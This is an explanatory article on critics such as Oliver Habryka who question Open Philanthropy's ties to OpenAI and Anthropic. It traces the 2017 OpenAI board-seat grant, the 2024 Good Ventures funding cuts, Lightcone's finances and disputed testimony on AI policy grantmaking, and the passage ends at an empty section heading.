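# Oliver Habryka and other LessWrong critics on Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI

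## The funder, its critics and the recorded ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Open Philanthropy is an American grantmaking organisation that changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. The Chronicle of Philanthropy puts its giving to the field at more than $580 million. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Its outlook comes largely from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

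People at Open Philanthropy have also been close to Anthropic's founders, and in 2017 the organisation gave OpenAI $30 million in a deal that included a board seat. Critics call this closeness "entanglement" and say it has distorted which safety work gets money. Oliver Habryka, one of the most prominent critics, leads Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the LessWrong forum and the Lighthaven venue in Berkeley. LessWrong is used by the rationalists, a community that studies reasoning and warned about advanced AI well before most people took the idea seriously. Habryka has his own interest in the argument, because Lightcone lost access to Open Philanthropy's grants when the funder withdrew from several areas in 2024.

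The critics make two separate accusations: that ties to AI companies shaped the grants, and that a single donor's politics and worries about reputation did. Habryka has put considerable weight on the donor's influence. He attributes the funder's reluctance to back right-of-centre policy work to Moskovitz's involvement with the Democratic Party, not to a conflict of interest. The history with OpenAI and Anthropic is relevant mainly to the accusation about companies.

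### How a grant gets made

The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has the money for grants but no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. An Open Philanthropy staff member, the "grant investigator", looks into a possible grantee, Open Philanthropy recommends a sum, and Good Ventures pays it. Wikipedia's *Good Ventures* also describes this arrangement, which is why Open Philanthropy's write-ups refer to grants it "recommended".

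Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are formally independent. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy said they were separate because it had long planned to work with many donors. That year, donors other than Good Ventures supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed. Tuna chairs Open Philanthropy, which in the same review called its public grants database "almost totally redundant" with the one Good Ventures keeps. Outsiders therefore have trouble telling whether a grant reflects the staff's judgement or the donor's preference, because both are recorded in the same way. Grants that staff never recommended, or that the donor would not fund, are not recorded.

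### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The oldest and best-documented tie is a grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving it $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) explained the grant at length because of its size and unusual structure. Good Ventures also has an entry for the same sum. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, was to join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

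The stated reason for the grant was influence. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI would probably do some good with the money anyway, but wrote that the case "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". Its reasoning went roughly like this:

- A handful of groups in industry were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the state of the art, and employed top researchers. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's London lab, fitted best.
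- If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely matter far more than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk.
- Nobody could plan well ten years ahead, so a close working relationship was worth more than a bet on one line of research.
- OpenAI had plenty of other income, so the funder would not be carrying it.

Open Philanthropy added that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as broadly as possible, but no longer knew of any clear disagreement. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records an October 2017 grant of $3.75 million over three years to that institute (MIRI), a much older group devoted to the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI received eight times as much, also over three years.

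The OpenAI write-up ends with a short disclosure. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

The disclosure matters more because, according to an earlier passage, Open Philanthropy had picked out OpenAI and DeepMind "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors" and consulted its advisers again while considering the grant. At least two of its AI advisers worked for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say which advisers it asked about OpenAI, or whether Amodei and Christiano stood aside. According to the write-up, OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the larger partnership.

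### What critics said at the time

Objections came within weeks. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued that the grant was a mistake whichever way OpenAI's research turned out. If the research did lead towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a second strong lab would make a race with DeepMind more likely, and racing teams skimp on safety. DeepMind could have stopped to check its work if it had a comfortable lead. OpenAI's habit of publishing would also help less careful groups catch up.

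Hoffman thought it more likely that the research had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, he argued, OpenAI was drawing money, talent, public attention and a fair amount of Karnofsky's time away from the groups that did work on the problem. He pointed out that the grant was larger than the funder's recent grants to MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI combined.

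Some readers disagreed in the comments. Andrew Schreiber agreed that an arms race was developing but thought DeepMind had done far more to start it, because its AlphaGo program's win over the Go champion Lee Sedol had alerted governments across Asia to AI. Another commenter said the picture of two rivals was wrong, since Facebook, Google Brain, Microsoft and Baidu all had serious research groups before OpenAI existed. A third thought OpenAI was already open in little more than name because of its safety-minded staff and, now, Karnofsky's place on the board.

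OpenAI became one of the leading AI companies, so the part of the argument that Hoffman thought less likely to apply now matters most. But that part is mostly an argument against OpenAI's existence. It counts against the grant only to the extent that the grant strengthened OpenAI, and $30 million was about 3% of the $1 billion OpenAI's backers had pledged.

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else for its board seat, most obviously an endorsement. Hoffman worried less about people who already followed AI safety than about a donor who, a year later, would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and take that as a sign of consensus.

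A blogger writing as Aceso Under Glass, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations, replied that Hoffman was treating everything as social manoeuvring and had not shown that support for one group devalues the others. The blogger suggested that OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice and been willing to give him the seat for free, but charged for it to have an excuse for refusing others. Alternatively, perhaps no other group could have absorbed $30 million. Hoffman answered that the second explanation contradicted the funder's own, which put the partnership ahead of the money. That seems right, but it does not rule out the first explanation.

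The 2017 dispute was about strategy. Neither of Hoffman's posts relies on the shared house or the engagement, although the funder had already published both facts. Hoffman had also once been Christiano's housemate. The charge that friendship and family biased the decision needs evidence from outside these posts.

Karnofsky stayed on OpenAI's board until 2021, but it is hard to establish what difference his seat made. In a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a commenter described OpenAI's Sam Altman as relaxed about the offer, which was more like inviting a friend to join in than selling a seat for cash. The same thread includes a warning that it is "pretty tough" to show what any one board member changed. The funder had rightly meant to ask whether the partnership produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities".

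### Anthropic: the founders, the investment and a new employee

In late 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they left partly because they thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial and neglecting safety. Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei had married by then, so the family connection that Open Philanthropy had disclosed when it funded OpenAI was now a connection to Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as chief executive and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board.

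Moskovitz was among Anthropic's earliest investors and served as a non-voting board observer. This was the couple's own investment, not a grant that Open Philanthropy recommended. The amount originally invested is unclear. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) describes a $500 million stake that the couple moved into a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest its returns. A New York Times article from the day Anthropic listed on the stock market, reproduced in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), dates the transfer to early 2025 and puts the stake's current value in the billions. The two accounts are consistent if the stake was worth $500 million around the time of the transfer, because investors valued the whole company at $60 billion in early 2025 and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed.

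The couple's spokesman told the Times that they had made the transfer to avoid profiting personally, but declined to name the nonprofit. Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

The transfer deals with private gain but does less about the wider worry, because a donor who plans to give the proceeds away still has more to give when Anthropic does well. Without the nonprofit's name, outsiders cannot check who controls the shares or which causes will benefit.

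Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, which Fortune reported the next month. According to Mathews and Goldman, Karnofsky became a "member of technical staff" under the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and worked on the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its more powerful models. Alexander Berger was running Open Philanthropy by then, so Karnofsky was not directing grants while working at Anthropic. Still, the move shows how easily a person could go from one institution to the other, and Joe Carlsmith's later move from the funder to Anthropic led to a separate dispute.

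Money may soon flow to the funder as well. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the listing price. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and says it is likely to be one of the two main channels for the new donations. Coefficient Giving, which funds scrutiny of AI companies, would then be advising people whose wealth depends on one of them.

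### The 2025 argument over candour

In March 2025 Wired published Steven Levy's profile of Anthropic, *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*. Asked about effective altruism, Daniela Amodei said she was not the expert, did not identify with the terminology, and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

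Members of the movement objected on the Effective Altruism Forum that this was misleading, and they had plenty of evidence. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, a public promise to donate to charity, and Askell was the 67th. Amodei had also written a guest post for GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Three of the movement's biggest funders (Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX) had invested early in Anthropic. Someone brought up the 2017 wedding page of Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, which said "We are both excited about effective altruism". Others thought it was unfair to use a wedding page.

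An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist said that the quotations, taken alone, painted a "pretty misleading picture" and that it would be better if the company were less evasive. But the employee added that a journalist can make almost anyone look bad by searching for their worst line, and that Anthropic is far closer to the movement than almost any other large company but much less close than an actual EA organisation. The employee also said that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic comes from people in the same movement. Another commenter compared the founders to lapsed Catholics, who can truthfully say their company isn't Catholic even if Catholics once invested in it.

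The lapsed-Catholic defence works for "I don't identify with that terminology", but less well for the overall impression the quotations gave. From them alone, a reader would have had a poor idea of how much the two worlds overlap. Levy's article mentioned Karnofsky's role in the same passage, though, so Wired's readers had more than the quotations to go on. The episode is evidence about how Anthropic's leaders talk to the press, but it provides very little evidence about how Open Philanthropy chose its grants.

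### What ties of this sort can prove

A conflict of interest is a private tie that could sway a decision, whether or not it did. By that definition, Open Philanthropy clearly had one in 2017, as the facts it published show. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* also acknowledges that many team members have close personal ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its work, and that these ties bring useful knowledge along with "actual, potential, or perceived conflicts".

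Showing that a tie changed a grant is much harder. The few people who worried early about AI read the same things, became friends, shared houses and in some cases married. They also tended to agree about which projects were promising, so their shared beliefs would have led to both the friendships and the grants even if friendship had no influence on grantmakers. A funder with no connection to the Amodeis could have found the 2017 case for influence over OpenAI persuasive, or could have rejected it.

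Each kind of tie could also influence the funder differently. Moskovitz's shares were a financial tie, which raises the worry that the donor's side gains when Anthropic does. The OpenAI grant also involved money, but it bought a board seat and no shares. Karnofsky's marriage and the shared house were personal ties, which are more likely to affect whom a grantmaker trusts and listens to patiently. Staffing ties, such as Karnofsky's later job, raise the question of whether people at the funder go easy on a possible future employer. The conflict-of-interest policy applies to team members, and Open Philanthropy's earlier version had headings for grant investigations and personal investments. Such rules can identify a shareholding or a marriage but are less useful against a shared outlook.

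One commenter in the 2025 argument said that groups that depend on a funder with links to Anthropic may soften their criticism of the company because they expect the funder to mind, even if it would not. If so, the field would have changed without any biased decision by the funder, and there might be no sign of it in the grant files.

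## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024, and the reasons given

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes" and, by default, stop expanding into new ones. Berger (2024) relayed the decision to the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* and apologised to grantees for the surprise.

Good Ventures said the cuts amounted to less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that rapid growth had "stretched us too thin" and that each new cause took up its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to fund fewer causes and choose ones its leaders felt more "bought in" to. It said the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities.

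The foundation also said that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Berger confirmed in the comments that Good Ventures had not deferred to Open Philanthropy on the pros and cons. An anonymous commenter had heard that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop the areas, so donor and staff may have disagreed less than it seemed. Berger also warned that staff would now need a stronger case for any grant likely to use up the donor's limited attention, so the decision could also affect grants in areas that stayed open.

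The 5% figure is a poor measure of the harm because it is a share of Good Ventures' budget, not of the budgets of the people who lost funding. Some of these fields had hardly any other donors.

### Which areas lost funding

Good Ventures never published a list. Grantees and commenters pieced one together, and some items have much better support than others.

| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures would not fund it | Position after October 2025 |
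|---|---|---|
| Farmed invertebrates, such as shrimp and insects | A grantee, Rethink Priorities, reported the exit; Moskovitz discussed his doubts about insect welfare | No announced change |
| Wild animal welfare | Rethink Priorities reported the exit | No announced change |
| Digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally) | Berger's announcement | Open |
| Rationality community building | An Open Philanthropy grantmaker confirmed the exit | No announced change |
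| Right-of-centre AI policy | Habryka's account; the October 2025 update implies earlier limits | Open to a wider range, case by case |
| Macrostrategy (big-picture research on humanity's future) | Habryka's guess; the October 2025 update implies earlier limits | Partly open, case by case |
| Human genetic engineering and reproductive technology | Habryka's account; another commenter listed gene editing | No announced change |

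Berger described digital minds as a possible new area that staff had wanted to explore and that Good Ventures did not plan to fund, so this was not really an exit. Work on invertebrates and wild animals, however, lost existing funding. Good Ventures' money had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Another donor, the Navigation Fund, agreed to keep Rethink Priorities' insect work going through 2026, but other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure replacement funding.

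For a long time, the evidence on whether Good Ventures would fund conservative policy work was unclear. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said in *lukeprog's quick takes* that his colleagues regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy work "to several funders". A commenter noticed that he had not mentioned Good Ventures and asked whether that meant it was closed to such work. Open Philanthropy had funded some conservatives before. In 2021 it supported a criminal justice programme at the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference.

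### Habryka and Moskovitz on the "blacklist"

Moskovitz answered critics at length under Berger's post. He has since deleted his forum account, as *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* notes, so his comments there now appear as anonymous. The replies and his old profile page show which were his.

The argument began when a reader asked why digital minds would take up more of the donor's attention than technical AI safety. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism. He suggested that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't think the work was valuable and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also suspected that the couple were avoiding anything that might hurt their reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might have downsides for them.

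Moskovitz replied that he believed all the areas were valuable in expectation. He called the second guess "basically right", although he thought the downsides affected the wider movement as well as the couple. He said, for example, that research on digital minds encouraged people to think that AI worries were about machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took back his agreement because readers thought he was talking only about public relations.

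Habryka's larger complaint was about how the cuts worked. He argued that if a foundation leaves one field, a group that works in two fields should still be able to get money for the other. Lightcone works on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded, but its work building the rationality community was enough to rule it out. Habryka called this a blacklist of "methods, associations or conclusions". In a later LessWrong discussion he said it also covered SPARC and ESPR, which run summer programmes for talented teenagers, and several Czech groups. He said multiple Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed the description to him. He asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy judge whether such groups reduced the risk from AI, or to judge for himself if he had the time.

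Moskovitz conceded most of this. He said that whether he had the time was "precisely the problem". He could not know everyone in the community, and he had disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust people by default. "Empirically, I don't sufficiently trust OPs judgement either," he added. He had started with narrower cuts, but he could not predict well enough from his first impression of a grant whether he would later regret it, so "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He wrote that he didn't "want to be responsible for that community anymore" and would rather lose some value than carry on as before.

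Habryka appreciated the candour and said he would not call the original announcement lying, but thought it should have been clearer that the policy worked like a blacklist. The two men largely agreed on the central fact that a group could lose its chance of a grant because of the community it belonged to, regardless of the value of its AI safety work.

### Was it about reputation?

Moskovitz objected strongly to "PR risk" as a summary of his reasons and asked people to quote him instead of paraphrasing. The other limits he listed were "energy, attention, stress, political influence", all of which he considered scarcer than money. He gave two examples. He was anxious about retribution for the couple's national political work, but believed in it and put up with the anxiety. He had also thought for a long time about whether insect welfare deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs,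 and still wasn't convinced. He wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over.

Habryka thought Moskovitz was wrong to feel he had to defend every grant. He argued that people let billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without an explanation, so they could also let one give money away without justifying each gift. Another commenter suggested endowing an independent body to make the controversial grants.

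Moskovitz had once proposed the same thing, and his team had told him it was naive. As an example of why, he said people in San Francisco widely blamed the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, the city's controversial district attorney. Their only connection to Boudin was a 2019 grant, for unrelated work, to a group that later backed him. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. A public statement explaining this had helped only a little.

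He also objected as a matter of conscience, saying he was tired of seeing "somebody I personally loathe getting platformed" and then learning he had paid for the platform. He blamed the rationalists' habit of "decoupling", or judging an idea separately from its author's other beliefs, for making room for such people. Habryka answered that any platform that works properly will host people its creators find despicable, and that refusing to fund such platforms is also a choice with consequences.

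Some readers thought conscience explained the cuts better than concern for reputation did. A commenter on the 2025 podcast post, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz objected on moral grounds to views on race that rationalist spaces tolerated, and that Habryka was presenting a moral disagreement as timidity. In the 2024 thread, another commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned work that Good Ventures was still funding. Moskovitz replied that he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

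Reputation was clearly one reason, as the Boudin story and his first answer on digital minds show. But his doubts about insects were about priorities, and he would presumably dislike paying for certain speakers even if nobody ever found out. The difference matters because a go-between might protect a donor's reputation, at least if critics were more forgiving than they were in San Francisco, but would not help a donor who feels responsible for where the money ends up.

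Habryka has since put more emphasis on how the donor and the staff communicate. In the Aceso Under Glass podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), he said Moskovitz grew more concerned with reputation between mid-2023 and early 2024. He argued that a project now had to be *obviously* low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. This fits Moskovitz's complaint about lack of time, and it would explain how a rule could exclude projects he might have accepted if someone had described them to him. The hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode, but it sent a written response instead.

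Both men describe Moskovitz limiting what his grantmakers could fund for his own reasons, and neither account depends on his investment in Anthropic. The 2024 cuts are therefore strong evidence for the accusation about a single donor's preferences but very weak evidence for the accusation about AI companies.

### The shortage of other donors

The cuts hurt so much because few other donors could replace Good Ventures. Habryka held Open Philanthropy largely responsible for this shortage of donors. He had spent years on projects meant to bring in more funders, mainly the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Lightspeed Grants. Jaan Tallinn gives much of his money through SFF, and Lightcone ran Lightspeed Grants. Open Philanthropy declined to fund this work and, Habryka said, repeatedly discouraged him from doing it.

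Another commenter asked why Open Philanthropy should pay for Tallinn's grant programme when Tallinn already wanted to give. Habryka replied that Lightspeed was supposed to attract other donors too, and that he had asked for development and running costs, not money to hand out. He conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" to leave those costs to Tallinn. He said the discouragement had mattered more, though he had mostly picked it up from conversations with Open Philanthropy staff and people close to them. He also said that he had requested funding about 14 months earlier and that, after six months of delays, staff had told him "out of the blue" that they would not fund any of Lightcone's projects except LessWrong.

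By that timeline, Open Philanthropy refused to fund some of Lightcone's work roughly eight months before Good Ventures announced that it was closing the area. Habryka attributed the refusal to his grantmakers at Open Philanthropy.

Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the lost time, and agreed that having Good Ventures as the only big funder caused many problems. He had felt that more donors were on the way when FTX's money arrived, and FTX's collapse left him fixated on the problem.

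Moskovitz hoped that new donors would work through Open Philanthropy and make it more independent of him. He said his apparent power came from the lack of other money, not from formal control, and he offered to leave the board. Habryka doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff would ever stop worrying about Moskovitz's reputation, whoever was paying. He thought a large new donor would do better to hire some of them away and start a separate organisation.

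### What it cost Lightcone

Open Philanthropy had been one of Lightcone's three main funders. It gave Lightcone more than $8 million over the years shown in Lightcone's donor chart, according to Pollock's *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*.

Open Philanthropy might have kept funding LessWrong if the donor had let it, since its own research on the site was favourable. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people doing promising work on catastrophic risks about what had helped them. According to Habryka's late-2024 fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the resulting estimates were that LessWrong had cost $46 per unit of impact, compared with $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality.

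Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, replied that LessWrong had probably done a lot of good. But he noted that surveys of this kind are bad at detecting harm, since they mostly reach people who benefited. He also suspected that extra money made less difference at LessWrong than at many other grantees, and he had no strong view on Lightcone's other projects. He said that because Good Ventures had left the area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue funding Lightcone or by how much, and he wasn't sure what it would have decided. This supports Habryka's claim that Lightcone did not get a decision on its merits, though it doesn't show that Lightcone would have got the money.

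The crisis had other causes besides Good Ventures. FTX's charitable fund had been another of Lightcone's three main funders. After the exchange failed, Lightcone handed over about half of what it had received from the fund and spent another 15% on lawyers. Tallinn helped pay for the settlement as an advance on future gifts, so Lightcone could expect only half as much from SFF until it had repaid $1.29 million. Lightcone had also spent $16.5 million on the hotel that became Lighthaven and about $6 million on renovating it, and it owes $1 million a year in interest.

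Lightcone's annual spending fell from about $8 million to about $3 million during 2023. By late 2024 Lightcone had around $200,000 in the bank and was asking the public for $3 million to cover the next 12 months. Those costs included two of its annual interest payments because it had postponed one.

It got through 2025, with donations roughly matching its net spending of $3.1 million. Those donations included mid-year money from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund as well as gifts from individuals. About $1.7 million of the spending went to LessWrong and other projects, $1 million to the postponed interest, and about $400,000 to Lighthaven, whose $3.2 million of revenue didn't quite cover its costs.

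For 2026 Lightcone said it needed about $2 million and hoped for $3 million. Below $1.4 million it expected to shut down, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere to preserve LessWrong's content. SFF offered to add 12.5% to donations of up to $2.6 million. Tallinn was also an early investor in Anthropic, so Lightcone's main remaining institutional backer has a financial tie much like Moskovitz's but has kept funding one of Anthropic's critics. Anthropic's own staff are another possible source of money, and one reader of the appeal asked whether a few rich employees might cover most of Lightcone's needs once the company had gone public.

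### The October 2025 update

On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures had partly changed its position. Good Ventures would now support work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas, such as macrostrategy. Open Philanthropy played down the change, saying that because it was working more with other donors, it could already hope to find money for promising projects that did not suit Good Ventures.

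The update makes Habryka's account of the earlier limits on conservative policy work more credible, since Good Ventures could hardly have widened what it would consider if there had been no limits. It also shows that the donor's objections could change within about 16 months, even on digital minds, Moskovitz's example of work that gave people the wrong idea about AI safety.

The update did not mention rationality community building, invertebrates or wild animals. In its appeal for 2026, Lightcone said Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" that kept it from recommending grants to Lightcone.

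## Testimony on whether company ties shaped safety and policy grants

In 2024 Michael Dickens wrote on LessWrong that people could not trust Open Philanthropy to do a good job on AI safety. About a year earlier, Dickens had considered it the gold standard for analysis in effective altruism. Dickens complained that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to do anything about companies that were speeding up dangerous AI, or to fund anyone trying to stop them.

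Dickens thought Open Philanthropy's closeness to Anthropic was part of the reason. Moskovitz had invested in the company, Open Philanthropy's staff might also profit from faster AI progress, and senior people at the two organizations were friends. Dickens agreed with the economist Bryan Caplan that friendship is often a bigger conflict of interest than money. A reader replied that "friends" was an understatement because Karnofsky was married to one of Anthropic's founders.

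The post didn't name any grant that Open Philanthropy had refused for Anthropic's sake. Dickens later admitted having thought the post had a good chance of being wrong and only about a 25% chance of being valuable. Most of the detailed testimony is in the comments, especially a long reply from Habryka.

### Habryka's reply

Habryka agreed with Dickens but thought the problems were "substantially broader". His main example was right-of-centre policy work, where he blamed Moskovitz's Democratic politics. He argued that any policy group that wanted to work with Republicans risked losing all its funding, so groups would steer away from the right and AI policy would become more partisan. He said Open Philanthropy couldn't warn groups openly, because the warning itself might make people annoyed with Moskovitz, and that grantees who didn't take the hint would get less and less money.

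Habryka was much milder about the companies. He thought Open Philanthropy no longer minded criticism of OpenAI, because the relationship had collapsed after OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He called criticising Anthropic "slightly risky". He thought a grantee could mix praise with criticism, but telling Anthropic that it was harmful or should stop would count against them. He said Open Philanthropy "used to be really crazy about this" and had become more reasonable. He did not think its worries about reputation did the most damage here.

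As Habryka described it, even the Anthropic risk was mostly about manners, because the grantee's offence would be poor judgement about how to spend social capital. Dickens described a quite different problem, a funder protecting its friends, although by 2026 Habryka had come to see the two as related.

### What Habryka knew and what he guessed

Habryka's claims rest on very different kinds of knowledge. He described his comment as speculation about people who take care to keep their behaviour deniable. He was confident of the broad trends but expected to have made more mistakes than usual.

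Habryka knew about Lightcone's funding first-hand. Several Open Philanthropy staff had told him about the rule against whole organisations, and other groups had told him they might lose all their funding if they started work in certain areas. He had inferred the claim about conservative policy work from things he'd heard. When a reader asked for examples, he said he knew of no public ones and was uncomfortable disclosing what organisations had told him privately.

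Much of the rest was guesswork, including most of a long list of people and groups he thought could no longer get money. The groups included MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller grantmaker. The people included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that Redwood Research, a technical safety group, would be turned down if it applied. He said he couldn't think of anyone he credited with creating or shaping the field who could still get funding.

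That was too strong, and Habryka soon added corrections:

- Carl Shulman, a researcher who belonged in the same group of early thinkers, could probably get funding.
- Open Philanthropy had fairly recently funded FAR AI, a safety research group, and AI Impacts, which studies the long-run effects of AI. Habryka's sense was that FAR AI had been unhappy about pressure to train new people instead of doing the intellectual work it thought important. He said he wouldn't be very surprised if the funding for AI Impacts ended, because it wanted to think about AI sentience.
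- The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded, and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest. Habryka guessed that they could otherwise get it.
- By "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work they thought most important.

The last correction greatly weakens the claim, because most funders turn down somebody's favourite project. The list also includes Carlsmith, presumably Joe Carlsmith, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time.

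Another reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had been the Future of Humanity Institute's most important funder, granting it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Habryka replied that he meant the funder as it had become since 2023, and that in 2022 it had funded nearly everyone on his list, directly or indirectly. Another called the claim about the field's founders "obviously false", because many of them now worked at AI companies or in government and didn't need grants. This didn't reassure Habryka, who thought the incentives inside the companies were worse.

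ARC and METR are the clearest case on the list of a conflict of interest changing where money went. But the conflict Habryka mentioned for ARC was between Christiano and an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and it led the groups to seek funding elsewhere. According to Habryka, they then took up a very large share of the money from other donors, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy. The entanglement did harm other groups, but not through favouritism towards an AI company.

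### The claims about policy grants

The most direct testimony for Dickens's side came from a commenter who worked on policy and was more comfortable than Habryka with ordinary politicking. This commenter had seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain multiple efforts" to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. The commenter thought Open Philanthropy would say that the messengers were too inexperienced and might do harm. The commenter saw a real trade-off, because people who understood the risks often knew little about policy and vice versa, but thought the funder had got it wrong too often. The commenter added that the blocking had become less severe over time.

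The same commenter said Open Philanthropy had steered many talented people towards evaluating models for dangerous abilities and towards voluntary responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's. The commenter thought "a bias toward trusting labs" largely explained this, and also described pressure to check in with people before saying or doing anything. The commenter doubted that the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which put extinction risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, would have happened if its organiser, Dan Hendrycks, had been closely tied to Open Philanthropy.

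Someone who had recently joined Open Philanthropy's AI governance team, speaking personally in another thread, said people there had been excited about the statement and had spent "a bunch of time" finding more signatories before it came out. The same person said staff did tell groups, including ones they didn't fund, when they thought a plan would backfire, but that none of them felt good about the status quo. This contradicts the commenter's guess about the statement. It doesn't rule out the claim about blocked efforts, because a dominant funder's advice can stop a project even when the funder means it only as advice.

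Trust in the companies could come from friendship, but also from an honest forecast. The policy commenter partly recognised this, suggesting that Open Philanthropy's staff saw many ways AI could turn out, including that "maybe Anthropic will just figure it out".

Muehlhauser worked on AI governance and policy grants. In December 2024, writing as lukeprog, he said he had believed since 2010 that if anyone built superintelligence under anything close to current conditions, probably everyone would die or be severely disempowered. He was less sure of this when he gave weight to other people's views. He thought people who believed it should say so loudly, but he also argued that most concrete progress came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, on things such as company safety policies, export controls on chips, and the government institutes that test AI models.

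Habryka replied that these efforts had probably done more harm than good, though he wasn't confident. He thought company policies were largely ineffectual and had delayed regulation that didn't rely on companies to supervise themselves. He also thought that work done in private, by people who couldn't state their real motives, was more likely to backfire. The two men disagreed about strategy, and neither man's argument required Muehlhauser to be protecting anyone.

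One commenter in Dickens's thread defended the political constraints, arguing that it seemed reasonable to give up some safety grants for political influence because the presidential election mattered a great deal for AI and the most important technical work was moving into the companies anyway. As an extreme case, the commenter would have given up all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding if that let Open Philanthropy choose the winning party in every presidential election until superintelligence.

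Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy would have very little influence on who won, that he thought its policy work was harmful, and that hiding the trade made it worse by leaving everyone confused about what the funder would support. Another reader said that if safety research was moving into the companies, a funder should want to build up research outside them, which is a good objection to the commenter's second reason. But the participants assumed that the donor's politics shaped the grants, and they said little about the companies.

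### Muehlhauser's account of what gets funded

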